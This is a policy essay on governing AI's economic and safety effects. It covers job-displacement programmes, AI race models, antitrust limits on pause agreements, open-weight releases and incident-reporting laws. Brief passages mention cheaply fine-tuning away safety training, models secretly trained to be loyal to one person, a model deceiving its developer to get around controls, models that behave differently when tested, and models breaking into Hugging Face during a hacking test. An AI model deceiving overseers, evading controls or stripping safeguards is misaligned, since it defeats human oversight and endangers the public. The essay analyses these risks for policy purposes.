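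Wyden's extension would begin only when unemployment reached 8.5%, which steady displacement would not cause. If AI displaced 1.5 million Americans a year and each spent six months out of work, 750,000 of them would be unemployed at any time, or about 0.4% of the labour force. Even if half of Goldman's 15 million lost their jobs in a single year and none found another, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 8.4%. An ordinary recession on top of that would trigger the extension. The official rate does not count people who have given up looking for work, so the extension would be less likely to begin if displaced workers stopped looking.

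Many displaced workers would get no unemployment benefits. The Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (2026) notes that most unemployed Americans may never apply for them. Freelancers, who usually don't qualify, were among the first to lose income. Writers' monthly earnings on one online platform fell by 5.2% within months of ChatGPT's release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

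### Guaranteed jobs and unconditional cash

A public job guarantee offers work to anyone who cannot find it. In 2020 the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl offered a job to every resident who had been unemployed for a year. Kasy and Lehner (2022), in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, randomly assigned about 60 participants to start either at once or four months later. They also compared the town with similar towns. The jobs raised people's income and sense of security, gave structure to their days and nearly eliminated long-term unemployment, but did not improve their physical health.

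India's rural job guarantee is large enough to study how a national guarantee would affect private employers, unlike a scheme in one small town. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023) studied a randomized improvement to its payment system in districts with about 19 million people. Poor households' earnings rose by about 14%, mostly because they earned more from private employers, who had to compete with the public scheme. This effect depends on employers still needing workers. If AI could do the jobs for less, a higher wage floor would encourage employers to use it.

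Unconditional cash goes to people whether or not they work. The largest American trial, which OpenAI's Sam Altman helped to fund, paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that the larger payment led recipients to work about 1.3 hours less a week and earn about $1,500 less a year. They were still almost $10,000 a year better off than the comparison group. Most recipients had not lost a job to technology, and 1,000 people in two states are too few to affect prices or wages. But cash is practical because nobody has to prove what caused a layoff.

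The next table shows what the programmes would cost if AI displaced 1.5 million Americans a year and all of them took part. The figures do not account for savings on other benefits.

| Programme | Assumed cost per person | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance, two years at $5,000 | $10,000 | $15 billion |
| One-year training grant | $10,000 | $15 billion |
| 26 more weeks of benefits at $450 a week | $11,700 | $17.6 billion |
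| Cash, $1,000 a month for a year | $12,000 | $18 billion |
| Public job for a year | $40,000 | $60 billion |

Even the public jobs would cost only about 0.2% of GDP, so displacement on the scale that Goldman forecasts is affordable. But if people could not find new jobs after a year or two, the number needing help would grow each year, and after ten years the public jobs would cost $600 billion a year.

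### Matching programmes to scenarios

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorts nine policy ideas by how severe displacement turns out to be, since nobody knows how much to expect. The company presents them as other people's proposals, not necessarily its own positions.

| Scenario | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Nearly all, including mild ones | Grants to employers for training, tax breaks for retraining, closing corporate tax loopholes, faster permits for data centres and power lines |
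| Moderate, with measurable wage and job losses | TAA for workers displaced by AI, taxes on computing power or tokens |
| Fast, with dramatic job losses | Sovereign wealth funds, value-added taxes, new taxes on business wealth |

The training grants would pay employers $10,000 a year for each trainee. The version of Trade Adjustment Assistance that Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outlined would start with about $700 million a year and grow if displacement increased. Spread across 1.5 million displaced workers, that is about $467 each. The budget would have to grow more than twentyfold to pay for the wage insurance in the cost table.

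It would also revive TAA's difficulty in deciding who qualifies. Hyman's study was possible only because investigators reached different decisions about similar groups of workers, even though they could look up import figures. No comparable record exists for AI. If benefits depended on the reason employers gave for a layoff, a worker laid off in May 2026 would have been far more likely to qualify than one laid off in October.

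Sorting ideas by scenario also assumes that governments will recognize the scenario in time. The OECD economist Stijn Broecke worries that rapid AI adoption puts strain on employment services and retraining, according to Asianet Newsable's *OECD Economist Says AI Is Not Eliminating Jobs on a Global Scale*. An agency that waited for measurable job losses before hiring staff and building a payment system might not be ready until the recession had ended. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) lists speed as one of three principles for future programmes, along with commitment and giving workers agency.

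Anthropic's scenarios differ only in economic severity, although fast automation and dangerous capabilities would probably arrive together. Its list for nearly every scenario includes faster permits, which the company advocates. These would help Anthropic build data centres sooner, even in a scenario where a slower pace would be safer.

### Whether compensation buys consent

Some supporters think these programmes would indirectly make AI safer, because people who feel secure are less likely to riot or to elect a government that abandons careful policy. They may also be more willing to accept useful AI and focus their opposition on dangerous AI.

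Some historical evidence supports the claim about unrest. Ponticelli and Voth (2020), in *Austerity and Anarchy*, studied European countries from 1919 to 2008 and found that riots, strikes and demonstrations became more common when governments cut spending. It is harder to show that unrest makes an AI catastrophe more likely. A government struggling to keep order may neglect AI safety, but it may also restrict AI to calm protesters.

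Less comfortably, an AI version of TAA could weaken opposition to faster deployment, since TAA was partly designed to weaken opposition to freer trade. Aho and Bayard (1984), in *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance*, explain that Congress created it as part of a package to win labour's support for trade negotiations. Richardson, in *Trade Adjustment Assistance under the US Trade Act of 1974*, lists its goals as easing the transition, compensating injury and "bleed[ing] political pressure for protectionism".

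There is evidence that such compensation reduces political opposition to trade. Margalit (2011), in *Costly Jobs*, matched data on TAA petitions with county results in the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections. Job losses caused by foreign competition cost President Bush more votes than other job losses did, but the effect was smaller where the government had approved help for more of the affected workers. Approval was not random, so those places may have differed in other ways, and a vote for Bush was not necessarily a vote for free trade. Kim and Pelc (2021), in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, used a more direct measure of consent to trade and found that places where more workers received TAA tended to make fewer requests for protection from imports.

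Voters may not respond to automation in the same way. In survey experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang told Americans about automation's threat to jobs. They became more worried but did not change their policy preferences. If fear for jobs produces little opposition to AI, compensating workers can do little to reduce that opposition. The local votes against data centres in November 2026 suggest that opposition has grown since Zhang's experiments, though most of those campaigns were about water and electricity.

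Compensation could also help voters judge AI by its dangers. Suppose faster AI would save a voter $1,000 a year through cheaper goods, but carries a 10% chance of losing their job, which would cost them $20,000. The expected loss is $2,000, more than the saving, so the voter opposes faster AI even if it is perfectly safe. The next table adds a risk of catastrophe. Its figures are based on Jones's value of $10 million per life and on AI companies paying any compensation.

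| Yearly chance that AI kills the voter | Net effect without compensation | Net effect with full compensation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$1,000, oppose | +$1,000, support |
| 1 in 20,000 | −$1,500, oppose | +$500, support |
| 1 in 2,000 | −$6,000, oppose | −$4,000, oppose |

Without compensation, the voter opposes AI however safe it is, which gives companies no reason to make it safer. Compensation makes the voter's support depend on the danger, as safety advocates would like, but this requires voters to know the danger. If the true risk is 1 in 2,000 and the voter believes it is 1 in 20,000, compensation leads the voter to support dangerous AI that they would otherwise have opposed, though only out of fear for their job.

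A government could reduce this problem by adopting safety rules and compensation together, so that companies could not get public consent by paying for compensation alone. Voters may be receptive to both. The Economic Security Project cites polling in which 57% wanted more government oversight of AI even if it slowed progress, and 58% thought the government's top priority should be new jobs and basic needs for displaced workers, even if that limited companies' profits. It also warns that cash should not become a justification for displacing people or a substitute for giving them a say in AI policy.

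### Jobs testing and supervising AI

Training displaced workers to test and supervise AI seems to serve both goals, and some of them could do this work well. A former nurse can notice bad medical advice that a programmer would miss, and a translator can check whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Vietnamese as reliably as in English.

Testing and supervising AI are unlikely to provide enough jobs for displaced workers. If five frontier developers and a government agency each employed 2,000 testers, the total of 12,000 would be less than 1% of the people displaced in one year under the Goldman forecast. Supervising AI in ordinary businesses could employ more people. If companies kept one supervisor for every 20 workers they replaced, a year's displacement would create 75,000 supervisory jobs, or 5% of the jobs lost. Keeping many more supervisors would remove most of the savings that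 led companies to use AI.

A broader count of AI jobs gives a more optimistic picture. About 6% of the workers in the Fortune survey said they had found a job that did not exist before AI. The question gave data labellers and compliance specialists as examples, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Six percent of a workforce of more than 160 million would be about 10 million people, which is hard to believe unless many respondents counted older jobs with new titles.

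Many such jobs also do little for safety. Data labellers often train models to do more tasks, sometimes including the labellers' own. Job gains are more visible in construction, where Goldman estimates that data-centre building has added 319,000 American jobs above the industry's trend since 2022, according to IBTimes UK. Those workers have a financial interest in a faster build-out.

The hardest testing, such as finding out whether a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, needs skills that a short course cannot provide. Governments would probably improve safety more by funding a few experts than by creating as many supervisory jobs as possible. Displaced workers could still fill some posts, but a government should not judge a testing programme by how many people it employs.

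### The effect on catastrophic risk

None of these programmes directly changes which models companies train, how carefully they test them or whether they release them. If the programmes affect the risk of an AI catastrophe, they do so mainly through politics, and the evidence from trade doesn't settle whether they raise or lower it.

Short-time work may be a modest exception, because it preserves people's ability to work without AI. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, much of the harm comes from industries that cannot stop using a technology after it proves dangerous. A bank could switch off a compromised AI system more easily if it had kept the people who know how to assess loans on three days a week, and could ask them to work five, than if it had dismissed them all. Neither Acemoglu and Lensman nor the studies of short-time work examine this benefit. To secure it, a government would have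 to pay for staff in a few essential services, such as hospitals, banks and power grids, long after an ordinary scheme would have ended.

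## Competition rules, licences and open models

Promoting competition might make AI more dangerous, while helping displaced workers seldom does. Economists usually want more companies to sell AI, because competition lowers prices and gives customers alternatives. Some safety advocates want fewer developers, agreements among developers to slow down, and limits on releasing model weights. In most other industries, regulators would treat such proposals as barriers to entry or a cartel.

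### A race with two teams or five

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument for having fewer developers. In its model, $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

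A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more than losing, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it already had a $1/n$ chance of winning, and its AI would now be less safe, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The two are equal when

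$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{so the chance of disaster is } 1 - \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, every team chooses complete safety. When $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, keeping $e$ at 1. When $\mu$ is 10, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, $\mu=1$ | 5 teams, $\mu=1$ | 2 teams, $\mu=10$ | 5 teams, $\mu=10$ |
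|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind can take few precautions without risking its lead. Extra teams usually add danger too. The exception is the middle row at $\mu = 10$, where only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

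Reducing enmity can help more than reducing the number of teams. With $\mu = 1$ and no information, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 80% to 50%, but halving the enmity between those two reduces it to zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that teams take more risks when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development at three levels of risk. Being behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development.

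The model has only one race, and it leaves out customers, regulators and any chance to punish a rival that breaks a promise. Only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas a real company in third place could also lose control of a system. In the model, a team with no rivals would take every precaution, but the dangers of that team having sole control of the most powerful technology in the world are not counted.

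### Newer race models

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that more labs mean more danger, but that the number of labs matters much less than whether a common rule limits their pace. In the paper, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, and arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

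A lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers the industry's cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $N$ is the number of labs, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ is the advantage from a month's head start and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, $r$ at 0.25%, $\kappa$ at 7.5% and $\pi$ at one half, this comes to about 8.3%. If the labs decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%, because one of them wins the prize in any case.

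The table shows how this affects the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. The prices come from a textbook model, not from Gan. In the model, each unit of AI costs $20 to supply, buyers want 100 units at a price of zero, and each $1 increase in price reduces demand by one unit.

| Labs | Price per unit | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
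|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $46.67 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | $40.00 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | $36.00 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | $33.33 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3 under a common rule | $40.00 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Going from three labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points and raises the price by a sixth. A research limit that applies to all three labs lowers the risk by 69 points and keeps them all in competition. A government that can enforce such a limit has much less reason to want a concentrated industry.

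Gan assumes the 75% figure for racing labs rather than estimating it, so these results describe a scenario. If racing labs run a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The main version also assumes that total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. When Gan gives each lab its own fixed danger, adding labs still raises the total risk in the cases tested, even though each lab may slow down.

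Newer work is more favourable to openness than *Racing to the Precipice*. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger that its research added. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave out some research, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, so the effect would be weaker. Gan also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Knowing about a rival's progress may therefore be dangerous in a single race but useful when companies have time to catch one another cheating.

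Reducing the number of American labs would also leave foreign ones in the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a contest between the United States and China would divert time and resources from safety research and make cooperation on it much harder. In the older model's terms, a merger between American labs might remove the rival with the least enmity.

### Why AI markets concentrate

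The industry may lose competitors even if nobody tries to reduce their number. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning one company can supply it more cheaply than several can, because training a model costs a great deal and serving another customer costs little. If a model costs $10 billion to train and $1 per unit to run, the average cost per unit is $2 for a company that sells 10 billion units and $6 for one that sells 2 billion.

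Korinek and Vipra's later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), adds that the same model can serve many industries, which spreads the cost further. It also examines the risk of the market tipping towards one company. User data can cause this, because more customers generate more data, which improves the model and attracts more customers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates this loop and finds that a market with several firms becomes a monopoly once the feedback is strong enough.

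Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition behind the frontier, because models that were recently the best are much cheaper to reproduce. A few large companies can also compete fiercely. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, because efficient firms may simply have won more customers.

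Vipra and Korinek recommend that antitrust authorities keep the market open to new entrants and stop a leading developer from extending its power into the businesses that use its models. They also recommend that regulators set standards for safety, privacy and reliability, because customers of a near-monopoly cannot easily punish it by leaving. Such standards suit safety advocates, but some developers may not be able to afford to meet them.

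### Licences and the cost of entry

In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and that the government be able to block models that fail. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compared the proposal to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that it keeps cheap generic drugs off the market.

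Like compulsory insurance, a licence burdens small developers most. If the required testing, security and legal work costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 20% for one with sales of $100 million. The large company might support the licence even if it did nothing for safety, because it would lose little and face fewer rivals. But the danger may still be real even if the rule benefits the companies that propose it.

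Thresholds are the usual remedy. The testing Amodei proposes would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would base audits on a company's revenue and resources and have a new official license the auditors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

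Neither revenue nor compute thresholds track danger closely. A revenue threshold, like the one in Sanders's stock tax, can miss a dangerous laboratory that sells nothing. A compute threshold becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. At the sixfold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 8 × 10²⁴ a year from now, which is below a limit of 10²⁵. Lowering the limit would cover that model, but would also cover smaller companies whose models are no more dangerous than those already on sale.

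Like that tax, a licence can discourage growth if all its duties begin at a single threshold, since a slightly larger training run could then cost a company $20 million. Regulators could phase in the duties as tests reveal more dangerous abilities, or the government could pay for the tests. Testing ten developers' models at $20 million each would cost $200 million a year. Government funding would keep the safety benefit of a licence and remove much of the disadvantage for entrants, although a company whose model failed would still lose its investment.

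### When an agreement to slow down becomes a cartel

In Gan's model, if only one of three labs slows to the coordinated pace, the risk falls from 75% to only 57%. A much larger reduction would require the labs to act together, which American competition law may forbid.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output. The features that would make the pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an illegal agreement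 existed.

Safety might not be a defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because its worst risks fall on people who are not parties to any sale. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general, who need not follow federal enforcement policy.

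The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. The table draws on Felstead and on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Sharing technical information about attacks and flaws | Low, if companies leave out prices and business plans |
| Each lab decides separately to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one lab's failed test can stop another's work |
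| Labs formally agree to pause together | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| A law requires all labs to pause | Very low, because the labs are obeying the law |

A real safety agreement need not raise prices. In Gan's model, a limit on research, unlike an agreement to sell less, frees computing power to serve customers. The limit could still harm customers later by delaying better models, and the companies could use meetings about research to discuss prices. The agreement would also protect whichever company was ahead when it began.

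On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was sceptical. He said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the companies were trying to keep rivals out. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, argued that genuine safety cooperation is already legal. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

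Bills in Congress were narrower than Amodei's request. In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced an exemption for labs that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill. Sharing information about threats is already the least risky kind of cooperation, so neither measure would clearly permit a joint slowdown.

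An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, lets courts judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by the rule of reason. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this as only partial protection. The companies also lack current official guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

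Antitrust experts were still debating an exemption in mid-November. Most of those surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one but wanted guidance, perhaps through letters in which officials say in advance whether they would challenge a particular plan. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

On 29 September, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. They promised to meet regularly to develop standards, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord sets no limit on the speed of development, so it does little to slow the race, but a company that helps write a standard can influence when a rival's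 model meets it.

A law that set the same limit for every developer would solve more of these problems than an exemption. It would bind labs that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Elected officials, rather than the companies that profit from the limit, would choose it, though the industry would still lobby over the details.

### Open weights and lower prices

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Its developer usually keeps the training data and methods private, so calling it "open source" is often misleading.

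Releasing a model's weights is among the most effective ways to spread AI's benefits. If a company charges $10 per million tokens for a model that costs $2 per million to run, an agency that uses 5 billion tokens a month pays $600,000 a year. If the weights were open, several hosting companies could offer the same model, and competition could push the bill towards $120,000. The agency could also keep confidential records on its own computers and adapt the model to its work.

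Independence may matter as much as price to poorer countries. A foreign company can raise its prices or withdraw its service, or its government can order it to. A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it, and local researchers can improve it in languages that a large developer ignores. An open model would also spare the country most of the licence fees in Wossnig's simulation, though it would still need electricity and imported chips.

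A developer that gives away its model's weights still has to pay for training, perhaps with revenue from cloud services or chips, or with government support. Without such funding, it would struggle to recover a $10 billion investment once rivals could sell the same model at cost.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with further training. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) shows that this can be done with one processor and less than $200. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can publish a corrected version but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

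This makes it valuable to wait before releasing a powerful model. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of enabling $100 billion of harm. Keeping it on the company's own servers for a year costs $2 billion in lost benefits but lets testers identify four out of five dangerous models before release. Waiting prevents $4 billion of expected harm, so it is worthwhile. If the chance of harm were 1%, waiting would prevent only $0.8 billion, and the company should release the weights at once. Waiting and releasing immediately are equally good when the chance of harm is 2.5%.

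The relevant harm from releasing an open model is what it adds to existing dangers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that researchers should compare an open model with closed models and with ordinary tools such as web search. They found too little evidence to estimate this extra risk for many kinds of misuse. If an equally capable open model is already available, withholding another does little for safety. Even a closed model is not completely secure, because thieves can steal its weights.

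Open models also help safety research, because outside researchers can examine their internal workings and test fixes without a company's permission. This helps most when researchers find a problem before many people have the weights, so developers could give selected researchers access first.

Rules written for closed models may ban open ones by accident. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to suspend or shut them down, according to WLRN. No developer could do that for copies of an open model on other people's computers. Required safety tests would also be harder for open models to pass, because testers would have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards.

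A limit that applied only to new frontier capabilities would preserve most of the economic gains. A clinic or school rarely needs the most powerful model and could use one that testers had already studied for a year. The limit would mainly hurt countries and companies that wanted to compete at the frontier, because they would still depend on a few suppliers for the most capable systems.

### Concentrated control as a danger

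Safety arguments for having fewer developers usually concern accidents and misuse by outsiders. But a company or government with sole control of the best AI could also misuse it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always needed. They are especially concerned about small groups with exclusive access to powerful systems, and about AI secretly trained to be loyal to one person.

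Competition policy is therefore also a form of safety policy, but only some of its tools limit concentration without adding another company to the race. One is blocking mergers between companies at different stages of the supply chain. If a cloud company bought a frontier lab, the number of labs would stay the same, but one owner would control both the lab's models and the computers that rival labs rent. Blocking a merger of two frontier labs is harder to judge, because it preserves a check on each lab's power but also keeps them racing.

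Large technology companies have stakes in leading AI labs. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic. American regulators have focused on such partnerships and acquisitions, according to a 2025 review by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Interoperability rules, which make different companies' products work together, may help both goals more directly. If a business can move its data and software to another AI provider in a day, the first lab to reach a new capability is less likely to keep its customers, so the reward for arriving first is smaller. In Gan's model, halving the advantage from a head start lowers three labs' research from 50% of their computing power to 8% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. That is a slightly larger reduction than removing one of the labs would achieve, and customers keep their choice of supplier.

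Gan doesn't study interoperability rules, so this is an inference about how they might work. Easier switching could also make companies race harder to improve their models, because a small lead would attract customers immediately. The outcome depends on whether customers care more about which company was first or which is currently best. Greenberg Traurig reported that the EU was considering treating AI companies as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act and requiring interoperability.

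Competition rules that keep the eventual winner from becoming a monopolist should also reduce the prize. If the prize made up 25% of the industry's final value instead of 50%, the risk in Gan's model would fall to 49%. Like the windfall clause, these rules would be difficult to enforce against a very powerful winner.

Public computing could give universities, small companies and independent testers access to chips without making them dependent on the largest firms. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples would cost about $175 million a year to rent. The safety benefit would depend on how people used it. If a government gave one ambitious start-up the whole cluster for a month, it would be funding another competitor at the frontier. A project limited to 500 of the chips for 30 days could run only about a twentieth as many operations, but that is enough for much safety research and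 many useful smaller models.

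## Reporting duties and money for oversight

Many of the measures discussed so far depend on numbers that nobody has. A corrective tax or an insurance premium needs an estimate of how dangerous a model is, and a fund for displaced workers needs a count of the jobs AI has removed. Reporting duties could supply some of these numbers fairly cheaply, and people can support such duties without agreeing on how fast AI should develop. Someone who fears extinction and someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may both expect the evidence to support their view. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told a conference that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

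In February 2026, however, the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### What employers would report

The main federal proposal on jobs is the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which U.S. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, listed companies and federal agencies would tell the Labor Department how many people they laid off because AI replaced them and how many they hired because of AI. They would also report how many vacated posts they left empty and how many workers they were retraining. The department would publish the data within another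 30 days and decide which large private companies should report too. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse in early January.

The bill's weakest point is that employers would decide for themselves which layoffs were "substantially due" to AI, and it sets no penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a bank loses a tenth of its customers, installs a chatbot and dismisses 100 clerks. It could defend reporting 100 AI layoffs, or 50, or none. It might report 100 to impress investors, or none if it feared a robot tax.

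The bill would also miss much of the effect on young people. A growing firm that uses AI instead of creating 30 junior posts would have nothing to report, because nobody ever held those posts. Freelancers who lose work would not appear in the reports either.

In New York, employers with at least 50 full-time workers must usually warn the state 90 days before a large layoff, and since March 2025 the notice form has included a box for automation. Amazon and Goldman Sachs filed notices in the following months, but hardly any employer ticked the box. In the EU, employers planning collective redundancies must give the authorities their reasons, but they do not have to identify AI specifically.

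It would probably work better to ask employers about things they know, such as which tasks they use AI for and how many people they employ in each occupation. Statisticians could then compare companies that use AI heavily with similar ones that use little of it. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would have added questions about AI to existing Census Bureau and Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would also have required large developers to report safety incidents.

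### What developers must report

Safety reporting is further along, because California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally. The quarterly summaries matter because a developer might use a dangerous model internally without ever releasing it.

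New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A privately held large developer must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Safety laws rarely collect this kind of information about who stands to gain from AI.

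The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The model's provider must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner–Hawley bill (not passed) | Listed companies, federal agencies, some private firms | US Labor Department | 30 days after each quarter |
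| New York layoff notices | Employers with 50 or more full-time workers | State labour department | Usually 90 days before a large layoff |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering an incident |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | EU AI Office | Without undue delay |

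California and New York both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger, but they define incidents narrowly. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and they did it during a hacking test, so OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in under either law, even though regulators need to learn from near misses like this.

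The compute threshold leaves another gap, because California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models trained with less computing power. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models fell below the threshold.

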